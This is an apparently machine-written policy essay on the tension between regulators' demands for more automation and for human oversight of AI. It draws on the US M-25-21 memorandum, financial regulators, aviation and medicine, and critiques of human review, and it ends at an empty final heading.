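# When regulators demand more automation and more human oversight at the same time

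## What the two demands are and why regulators make both

Regulators in finance, aviation and healthcare often press firms to automate a task and also require them to keep people in control of it. Governments do the same to their own departments. People disagree about whether an organisation can satisfy both demands, partly because the demands are loosely worded. Pressure to automate may range from a legal order to an informal suggestion. "Human oversight" may mean that a clerk approves every case or that an executive signs a form before the system goes live.

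*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a US government memorandum known as M-25-21, contains both demands. Russell Vought issued it in April 2025 as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. He ordered agencies to speed up their use of AI. Each large agency had 180 days to publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI use, and every agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting adoption.

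Vought set requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Diagnosing patients, judging eligibility for benefits and screening job applicants are all presumed to be high-impact. An agency must test such a system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight and intervention, give affected people a way to appeal, and take feedback from users and the public. Agencies had one year to comply, after which they had to stop any use that still fell short.

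The memorandum covers only agencies' own use of AI and leaves national security systems to other policies. A June 2026 directive from the president also pushed national security agencies to move faster on AI and sought deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### How hard regulators push for automation

M-25-21 applies the most direct kind of pressure, a command. But Vought set no response time or number of cases per day, so an agency can obey the order and still have an official look at everything the software produces.

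A speed or volume standard can be far more restrictive, even if it doesn't mention automation. EU law requires banks to complete an instant payment in euros within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. No bank could meet that deadline if a clerk handled each payment, so the rule in effect requires automation.

Official bodies also encourage firms to automate. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities but cannot bind them. Its consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), offers firms twelve practices to choose from and disclaims any wish to influence which technology a firm adopts. It also warns that a firm without AI may be less able to monitor and manage risks such as fraud. Better Markets, a group that usually argues for tighter financial rules, praises this warning in its *Response to Consultation*.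 Such encouragement has no legal force, but a bank may well expect its supervisor to ask about it.

### What a duty of oversight can require

A rule on human oversight may contain any of four obligations, and they differ enormously in cost.

- A person decides each case. Insurers in Medicare, the US health programme for older people, must have a clinician review a refusal of care on medical grounds.
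- A person watches the system and can intervene. Under M-25-21, agencies must provide for intervention in high-impact uses and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe that limits serious harm.
- A named person answers for the system. Vought requires a signature from the individual who accepts the risk of each high-impact use.
- The affected person can ask for a human. Agencies must offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

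Vought did not make case-by-case approval a general requirement. He explained in a footnote that some safety mechanisms must act at once to prevent harm, and waiting for approval would defeat their purpose. The agency must still work out who oversees such a mechanism and who is accountable for it.

How an organisation meets these obligations from day to day is a separate matter. The Financial Stability Board lists six common forms of oversight.

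| Form | What people do | The board's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves each decision before it takes effect | Approval of a health insurance claim |
| AI-in-the-loop | People stay in control and use AI to help them monitor | Staff respond to automated alerts |
| Human-on-the-loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed | A chatbot handles routine questions and alerts staff when a customer sounds frustrated |
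| Human-in-command | People set the system's limits and purposes and judge its overall results, not single decisions | AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little human input |
| Kill switch | People can stop or restrict the system at once | Shutting down algorithmic trading |
| Contestability | Affected people can appeal an output to a human and obtain redress | A customer challenges an AI-enabled loan refusal |

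A firm can combine several of these, but they differ in an important way: how the work grows with the number of decisions. With a human in the loop, every additional case takes up more of somebody's time. Contestability takes staff time only when someone complains. Setting limits for a system, or keeping a switch ready, takes roughly the same effort for a thousand decisions as for a million, although the harm from a badly chosen limit grows with volume. A single rule can also mix these approaches. In October 2026, for example, the board called for risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

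None of the six labels guarantees that the oversight works. The Financial Stability Board reserves the word "meaningful" for oversight by people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, as opposed to box-ticking. Reviewers also need time. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, argues that organisations usually install these systems to make decisions faster, so the reviewer's time is the first thing at risk. The paper also borrows four conditions from the researcher Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means of overriding the system, the information to judge its decisions, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. Someone whose bonus depends on the number of files closed would fail the last condition even if they met the other three.

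### Why regulators want both

The case for automation rests on coverage, speed and consistency. Software can examine every payment, while a team of investigators could examine only a sample. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms have reported gains in both speed and accuracy when AI helps to check customers' identities. A program also applies the same criteria to every file, while officials become less consistent as they tire. Governments have the further aim of saving money. Vought's stated aims include lower costs and better public services. When the White House (2025) announced the memorandum, Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed a widening gap in AI adoption largely on needless bureaucracy and outdated procurement.

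Regulators demand human oversight partly because automated systems make errors. Designers make assumptions about the conditions a system will meet, and some of those assumptions prove wrong. The EDPS cites a Tesla on autopilot that failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016, with fatal results. Oversight is also meant to protect people's rights when a system makes decisions about them. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group existed but had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The third reason is accountability. A court or a parliament can question an official but not a statistical model, and the Financial Stability Board insists that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even where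 machines do most of the monitoring. The EDPS cautions that an organisation can also add a human overseer in order to have someone to blame.

Both lists of reasons stem from automation's scale and consistency, which helps explain why one regulator can sincerely hold both. These qualities make automation attractive, but they also make its mistakes dangerous. A faulty scoring rule repeats the same mistake on everyone it covers, while a careless official harms only the people whose files they handle.

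The two demands can come from a single rule, from different rules by one regulator, or from different regulators. M-25-21 contains both, so at least one office can see the tension and amend the text. The agency that runs Medicare sets insurers deadlines for answering requests to approve treatment, and requires a clinician's review elsewhere in its regulations. In federal hiring, the demands come from different regulators. Under M-25-21, AI that serves as a principal basis for hiring decisions is presumed to be high-impact. In August 2026 Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, wrote to department heads that failure to adopt AI may be harming the "efficiency and quality" of recruitment, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026). An agency's hiring office then has to reconcile the two by itself.

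### When the demands truly conflict

The two demands conflict when a rule requires a review that takes more time or attention than people have, either because the deadline is too short or because there are too many decisions to review. If a decision must take effect within ten seconds and a proper review takes two minutes, a requirement for prior human approval can't be met, even by hiring more reviewers.

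Suppose a system produces 2,000 cases a day and a careful review takes six minutes. Reviewing every case would take 200 hours a day, but ten reviewers with seven useful hours each can supply only 70. The organisation can hire about 19 more people, send fewer cases to review, or let the average review shrink to about two minutes. The third option is the most likely to happen by default because it needs no budget or decision.

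The EDPS describes two such cases. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help each would get. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme of 2016 to 2019 compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices for the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Neither case isolates the effect of time pressure, because managers in both also made their preferences clear, so giving staff more time might not have been enough to fix either system.

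People can stop paying attention even when they aren't overworked. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver's only duty was to oversee the car, but investigators found that the driver was watching a television show on a phone.

Some officials now state the capacity problem openly. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) quoted Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, who said of the human in the loop that "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas would let AI agents do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. A larger budget would ease this conflict, since it comes from a shortage of staff. For routine tasks, Rojas's arrangement could well comply with M-25-21, which has no general requirement for a person to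 approve each action. The conflict arises in high-impact uses where the only suitable oversight would be a person reading the file. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the other side at the same event. He compared deploying AI to handing a gun to a child, saying "you are still responsible for the consequences", but his argument is about accountability and doesn't resolve the staff shortage.

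Many apparent conflicts disappear once it is clear which form of oversight the rule requires. A ten-second payment leaves no time for a human in the loop, but a bank can still pay on time while having limits that people set in advance, a kill switch, and a way for customers to complain the next morning. These measures may not be enough.

Other conflicts are resolved only on paper. The Office of Personnel Management reasons that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the AI-assisted work, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for the decision. The use then falls outside the high-impact class, and the agency need not carry out the testing, impact assessment and monitoring. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected, telling FedScoop that a tool that summarises candidates and recommends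 some of them will plainly have a large bearing on who gets hired. The EDPS, by contrast, presumes that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone. The reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when other evidence contradicts it. Police in Durham, England, began using a tool to predict reoffending in 2017, and although officers had the final say over custody, they frequently followed its score.

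The personnel office's position is coherent if the independent review takes place, but the volume of files may leave too little time for it. If an agency relabels a tool because an official checks it, and then gives the official two minutes per file, it ends up without the safeguards or a real check.

By the one-year deadline in April 2026, some agencies had moved high-impact AI uses into a lower class, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Energy reclassified two general office assistants, for which the lower class may well be right, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses in operation and retired or pulled back four more. Waivers were rare. Under M-25-21, a chief AI officer who grants one must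 justify it in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary.

The Department of Homeland Security has since gone further. A directive that took effect in September 2026 lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its list of prohibited uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop (*What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, 2026).

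There are four views on what to do when the demands for automation and oversight really do conflict. Some people think oversight fails mostly because organisations design it badly, and that better tools, workloads and incentives would let people keep control at scale. Others would limit automation to the tasks and speeds that people can supervise. A third group doubts that any individual reviewer can provide effective oversight, and would instead have institutions justify and test a system before its use and audit it afterwards. The fourth and most radical view is that regulators should drop the human check where a machine performs better alone, because the check then only adds delay and error.

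## Views that keep people in charge: redesign oversight, or limit automation

People who hold the first two views agree that humans should stay in charge of automated systems, but they disagree about how much automation that allows. Computer scientists, philosophers and, recently, financial regulators have argued for better-designed oversight. Pilots and doctors, who supervise automated systems themselves, argue for limits on automation.

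### Designing oversight for the task

The argument for redesign runs roughly as follows.

1. How much a machine does and how much control people have are separate matters, and a good design can score high on both.
2. People control a system when it responds to their reasons and when someone who understands it answers for what it does. Being present at every decision doesn't guarantee this, and isn't always necessary.
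3. Overseers often fail because somebody gave them an unsuitable task, too little information or a badly designed job. Organisations can change all of these.
4. An organisation can therefore automate at scale and keep people in control, if it designs oversight for the task.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, defended the first premise against Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 model, which ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. At level 1 people do everything. At level 5 the computer acts once a person approves its suggestion, at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 10 it acts with no human involvement. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman instead put automation and human control on separate axes, and illustrated them with four ways of giving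 a hospital patient pain relief.

| Human control | Automation | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine at regular intervals |
| Low | High | A machine chooses each dose from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, none of which measure how much pain the patient feels |
| High | Low | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lock blocks the next one, typically for 6 to 10 minutes |
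| High | High | The patient squeezes the trigger, software works out a suitable dose and prevents an overdose, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre |

In the last design, nobody approves individual doses. Engineers and doctors set the limits beforehand, the patient decides when to ask for a dose, and control-centre staff look for failures and study the records to improve the next model. Several people share control, each doing a part that suits them.

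Shneiderman doesn't recommend this combination for everything. An airbag or a pacemaker has to act before anyone could intervene, so its safety depends on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring during use. He also warns against too much automation, and his example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the system couldn't fail, so they left it out of the manual and pilots got no training in how to override it. But he warns that people with too much control also make deadly mistakes, which is why pilots can't engage a jet's reverse thrusters until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

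The framework shows that high automation and high control can coexist, but it is weaker evidence that a bank or a benefits office could achieve both. Many of Shneiderman's examples are devices such as lifts and cameras, whose users want the result and notice quickly when it is wrong, as when a lift stops at the wrong floor. An official watching a stream of benefit decisions gets no such signal when one is wrong. Shneiderman also acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control, so whether a design rates as "high" is partly a matter of opinion. He leaves open how people can keep their skills or stay vigilant when they rarely have to act.

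### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose an account of what it means to control a system without approving each of its decisions. They first developed it for autonomous weapons. Their account is broader than the "meaningful" oversight that the Financial Stability Board describes, because it covers the whole arrangement of machines, designers, operators and institutions, not just the overseer. They point out that someone can be in the loop and still lack control. For example, a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on affects the outcome but has neither the information nor the options to control it.

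They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow the test for this from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a system that has to detect whether children are present at a military target must be one that would report children if they were there and wouldn't if they weren't, across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that haven't occurred yet. The system must also change its behaviour if the commanders' relevant reasons change.

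A good track record isn't enough to pass this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. Researchers then discovered that it was detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves in its training pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud filter that blocked payments because of the customer's postcode could have the same defect, even if it did well on last year's cases.

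*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with the usual engineering definition of control, which is based on the causal link between an operator and a machine. Tracking concerns how closely the machine's behaviour follows people's reasons and goals, so a system could satisfy the condition with no one at the controls. An organisation can therefore also improve control by changing the surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

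Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system meet two conditions. That person must be able to understand the system's capabilities and possible effects, and must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person meet both conditions. In their example, programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. As a result, nobody is in a position to prevent the accident.

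A bank that buys a model from a supplier could easily end up the same way, because the engineers who know the model's flaws work for the supplier and the executive who signs for it works for the bank. Vought's requirement that a named official accept the risk of each high-impact use would satisfy tracing only if that official could also understand the system, so training and the choice of official matter as much as the signature.

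The theory doesn't settle whose reasons a system should follow, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about this. They also accept that a system under full human control can serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports a more technical objection, that later work on tracking confuses what motivates a person with the facts that justify an action. Such facts are the same for everyone, so tracking them can't show who is responsible. This seems to damage the theory's foundations more than its use in practice, since tracing already identifies a responsible person. Vagueness is the bigger practical problem. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found no consistent picture of which conditions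 are essential, although tracing and tracking both came up often. A regulator who wrote "meaningful human control" into a rule today would have to spell out what it required.

### From single outputs to whole processes

Some financial regulators have moved towards this view, mainly for practical reasons. In May 2026 Risk.net reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider human checks on individual outputs inadequate for managing generative AI, which produces text and other content on request. They want firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the entire process, as they did before they used the technology. A bank that drafts customer letters with AI would then need someone to answer for the choice of model, the data, the testing and the complaints, and couldn't rely only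 on a clerk to check each letter.

The following month, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden (2026), went further in *Agents of change*. She said that if AI agents trade or shop on a customer's behalf, relying on a human in the loop for everything they do is "unlikely to be realistic", and that regulators may need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, called this a potential shift, because the Bank had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were sufficient. Firms had voiced similar doubts about the human in the loop in the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

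These officials make a good case that checking single outputs isn't enough. Making someone responsible for the process may not be enough either, and Breeden didn't claim that it would be. An accountable executive might never look at the system, just as a reviewer might never read the files.

### Better tools and better jobs for overseers

Supporters of redesign therefore also need to show that they can make the overseer's job workable. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists a task that resembles much real oversight. The participants had 20 minutes to check 82 student answers graded by an AI system, less than 15 seconds for each.

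Many participants tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they worked out where the AI tended to award undeserved points and looked there, or when they concentrated on borderline grades. Some also liked choosing tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, so overseers don't always prefer the methods that catch mistakes. The participants wanted a clear description of their role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, work that affected the result, and contact with other overseers.

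Faas and colleagues combined these findings with research on what makes any job satisfying and drew up twelve considerations for designers. The job should be stimulating, let people build and use expertise, leave them some freedom in how they work, connect them with colleagues and keep demands tolerable. This is sensible, because a bored or isolated overseer will probably stop looking for errors. But the participants only designed their interfaces on paper, so the workshops didn't test whether such an interface would help people find more errors.

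For AI agents, Van Clief and McDermott (2026) propose a much simpler approach in *Interpretable Context Methodology*. They divide a job into stages, each with its own numbered folder. The agent writes the result of each stage as an ordinary text file, which a person can read and correct before the next stage begins. For example, if the agent has misunderstood the research, the person can fix that before the agent writes a report based on the mistake. The method suits work done one step at a time, and they acknowledge that conventional software is better at running many tasks at once. The method makes each review easier and more useful, but somebody still has to do the reviewing, so it offers little help to an organisation with thousands of cases a day.

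### Single errors can go unseen

The main objection to redesign is that people who oversee a whole process may miss mistakes in individual cases. Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 100,000 claims a year, of which 1,000 come from people with an unusual work history. If the software gets half of those wrong, the 500 mistakes add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate. A manager who follows the overall rate could easily overlook them, while a clerk who read one of the files might have spotted the problem at once.

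Supporters of redesign can reply that a clerk who reads single files cannot detect other errors. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run a consortium in which banks, technology firms and academics discuss AI. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, one of the consortium's groups warned that related errors may spread slowly across firms and become apparent only when someone compares firms. Each decision could look reasonable to the person who approves it.

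Oversight of the process can also include checking individual claims. If the benefits office checked a random 2% of its claims, the sample of 2,000 would contain about 20 from people with unusual work histories, and about 10 of those decisions would be wrong. A careful reviewer who sorted the results by type of claimant would notice the pattern. The office could also test the software on invented claims that differ only in work history. Members of the consortium suggested a broader test, in which firms simulate bad outcomes and observe how their systems respond to unexpected data.

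This reply works much better for repeated errors than for isolated ones. An isolated mistake has only a 2% chance of being in the sample, and the person it harms may not know enough to appeal. An organisation might accept that risk when it can correct the mistake a week later. When a mistake could kill someone, the organisation needs either to check every case or to build in a limit, like the lock on the pain pump, that prevents the worst outcome even if nobody is watching.

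### Limiting automation to what people can supervise

Pilots' unions and medical associations start from the work that skilled people do when something goes wrong. Their argument is roughly this.

1. Technology fails, and it meets conditions that its designers didn't foresee.
2. Trained professionals keep people safe by adapting to those conditions. To do so they have to be present, alert and in charge.
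3. If a firm removes a professional, or lets a system run beyond what that person can follow, it removes this protection.
4. Nobody should remove it without first showing that the result is at least as safe.
5. Automation should therefore assist professionals, and should go no further or faster than they can supervise.

Pilots have objected to a plan to leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps. According to EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, aircraft manufacturers proposed the idea because cockpits are already highly automated, and saw it as a possible step towards single-pilot flights. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, set out its objections for the assembly of the UN's aviation agency. It argued that a lone pilot has more work, might fall ill, and has no colleague to stop a small problem from growing into a serious error. It also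 listed fatigue and security as concerns. More generally, it argued that pilots reduce risk on every flight by adapting to changes in the weather, the passengers, the aircraft's systems and the political situation on the ground.

The US pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), makes the same point more strongly. Its *New Aeromedical Study Raises Critical Safety Concerns Over Proposed Reduced Crew Operations* (2025) calls two well-trained and rested pilots the most important safety feature on any airline flight. ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026) quotes a letter that refers to the "certain fallibility of technology" and says technology should assist professionals, not replace them.

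Unions want to protect jobs, just as airlines and manufacturers want to cut costs. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *ITF and ETF stand with pilots over safety threat* dismisses the plan as driven by profit. Neither side's interest shows who is right, but EASA's own study gives the pilots some independent support. It concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet demonstrate equal safety. In ALPA's *RCO Update* (2025), the union's president, Jason Ambrosi, recalled earlier talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 and said this push had stalled.

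One argument against reduced crews is that airlines should keep two pilots until somebody shows that fewer would be as safe. This is a strong argument because it leaves the question to evidence. A second argument is that taking pilots out of the cockpit is dangerous in itself. Ambrosi seems to believe this too, since he rejects reduced crews whether regulators call the idea a "smart cockpit" or anything else. No test result could satisfy someone who held this second view consistently, and the unions' safety data about present-day cockpits can't support it.

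Doctors make a similar argument about judgement. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). The AMA prefers the phrase "augmented intelligence", to stress that the technology should enhance what people do. It wants physicians to review and validate AI outputs (Lagasse, *AMA says doctors should be at the forefront of AI*, 2025). In June 2026 its delegates told its leaders to seek laws requiring that AI tools be used "at the direction of the treating physician", with auditable data to demonstrate safety and efficacy (Awesome Capital, *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI*, 2026). The association applies this principle to insurance coverage decisions as well as care.

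The World Medical Association, which represents doctors internationally, takes a more flexible position in its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). It also wants AI to strengthen human judgement, not replace it, but it accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently as long as humans remain accountable. This exception makes the need for a doctor to look at every result depend on the task, which brings the association quite close to the supporters of redesign.

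Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, reach a similar compromise from the other direction. They build on Shneiderman's work and the idea of meaningful human control, but would limit what AI may decide according to the risk. AI could handle routine matters, such as data entry, on its own. For moderate risks, such as content moderation, it could propose decisions under human supervision. For surgery and weapons, it could only support a person who makes the final choice. They also require that the person's choice take effect, so a hospital couldn't use a diagnostic system that overruled a doctor's correction. The hard part is deciding which risk class each task belongs in.

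### Delay has victims too

Limiting automation to the pace of its supervisors can hurt the people who have to wait. If the organisation with 2,000 cases a day refused to act on the 1,300 that its ten reviewers don't have time to check properly, 13,000 people would be waiting after ten working days. Some of them might need medical treatment or money for rent. Keeping a person in charge can also be dangerous because people make mistakes that a machine would have prevented.

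Delays can do serious harm in cybersecurity. Breeden warns that once a software company releases a patch, attackers can study it to work out the flaw it fixes, leaving every bank that hasn't installed the patch more exposed than before. If AI finds flaws faster than staff can approve the repairs, requiring a person to examine each repair would leave customers at risk. But Breeden also notes that hasty repairs can do damage, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted organisations' operations in 2024.

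Supporters of limits can reply that people often get most of the benefit of automation while keeping the human supervisor. EASA now plans to develop its smart-cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots. If a new device detects that a pilot is drowsy, passengers benefit immediately, with both pilots still in the cockpit. Waiting to cut the crew mainly costs airlines money, and passengers lose little, so it seems reasonable to demand proof before any reduction.

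The reply is much less convincing where skilled people are scarce. Giving each doctor a tool doesn't help patients who have no doctor, and a demand for proof can block automation permanently if regulators never allow the trials that might supply it. So anyone who defends a limit also has to say what evidence would lift it. The World Medical Association's exception for well-defined tasks is a start, although it doesn't specify how well the machine must perform. The AMA's delegates have at least asked their association to study how regulators might license autonomous systems, in the same resolution that called for physicians to direct the use of AI.

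## Views that doubt the individual reviewer: oversight by institutions, or no human check

Redesigned oversight and limits on automation both rely on people who can catch a machine's mistakes. Green (2022) reviewed the research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and concluded that people mostly can't. Green and others with similar doubts want institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to be accountable for automated systems.

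1. Overseers often miss a machine's errors, and when they overrule it they frequently make things worse.
2. Training, explanations and the authority to overrule haven't reliably fixed this.
3. A rule that requires an overseer still reassures the public, so organisations can use systems that people would otherwise reject.
4. When such a system does harm, the overseer takes the blame, and those who chose and built it escape.
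5. Organisations should therefore have to justify a system, and show that its safeguards work, to a body that can refuse it.

### What 41 policies ask for

Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned disputed American tools, either risk scores for criminal defendants or a score that helps child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate. Green found three approaches to oversight across them.

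| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant decision based "solely" on automation | 20 | The EU's data protection law, the GDPR | A token human role is enough to escape the rule |
| Human discretion over the decision | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People tend to overrule the machine in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No policy defines it precisely, and its usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

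Bans on "solely" automated decisions offer the least protection. In courts and child welfare, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the ban changes nothing. Many of these laws also let people ask for a human review afterwards, but that helps only those who know they can ask, and only once the harm has begun.

Human discretion has a poor record too. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges make the opposite mistake, often detaining defendants despite a risk-score recommendation to release them. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

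Under policies that call for "meaningful" input, reviewers should generally be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the other evidence. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training.

This counts against the rules as governments have written them, but it doesn't prove that redesign would fail. Green calls whether redesign could improve oversight an open empirical question, and mentions one promising technique, which is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's.

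The EDPS reached a similar conclusion in 2025. It listed twelve flawed assumptions about human oversight: two about the technology, seven about how people and machines interact, and three about how people behave. One is that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, though many systems have no mechanism for doing so. Another is that a human can make up for a defective system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or unsuitable cancer treatments, and its suppliers counted on oncologists to notice, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough.

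The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests first. This casts doubt on the expectation that an employee will protect outsiders from the employer's own system. But the EDPS draws a milder conclusion than Green. It treats the overseer as one safeguard among several, and recommends better working conditions, more time and clearer interfaces.

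### How an overseer can make a bad system acceptable

Green's second complaint is that these rules legitimise systems that nobody has shown to be good enough. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that they used their own discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and then it needs to be accurate and fair. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was accurate or fair.

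Agencies can also point to human review when the public criticises their software. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise. When critics objected, the service said it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) argue that systems which only appear to involve human judgement complicate collective decisions about automation. That seems right, since voters who believe that a caseworker decides have little reason to ask how good the software is.

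The overseer can also end up with the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls a person a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure in a system they barely controlled, and so protect the technology's reputation. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe and the designers had left out the indicator.

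The 2018 Uber crash shows how quickly blame can shift to the human overseer. The safety driver was watching television and was partly to blame. But the car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber would probably not be at fault. Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

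Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the manufacturer was held responsible. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of inquiry preceded the news coverage. Operators are more likely to be blamed when an accident makes headlines at once and they seem to have been able to prevent it. A legal duty of oversight makes someone seem able to prevent an accident. But Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea and studied public perceptions more than court rulings, so her work can't show how often overseers are blamed unfairly.

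### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, makes review even harder. They write about policing, where officers use it to draft reports and summarise evidence. An older, purpose-built tool produces something like a risk score with a known error rate. An officer can account for facts the tool didn't include, such as the suspect having since moved away, without redoing its calculation. A general-purpose system writes the whole analysis. To find a mistake in it, the officer must already know the right analysis or work it out from the file, which is the work the system was supposed to save. They conclude that police forces can't have both the promised productivity and real review.

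This argument rests on reasoning about the task, without measurements of officers at work, and it is a little too strong. Suppose an officer needs an hour to read a case file and half an hour to summarise it. With a machine-written summary, a careful reviewer still has to read the file but saves most of the half hour, so some of the benefit remains. But if the force planned on saving the full 90 minutes, officers can meet that target only by skipping the file.

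Relins and Birks also doubt that rules can reserve careful review for "high-stakes" uses. A supervisor might rely on a summary of an incident report, which looks like routine paperwork, to decide whether a vulnerable person needs protection. A police force could therefore label all its tools low-risk in good faith and still let them influence its most serious decisions.

### Oversight by institutions

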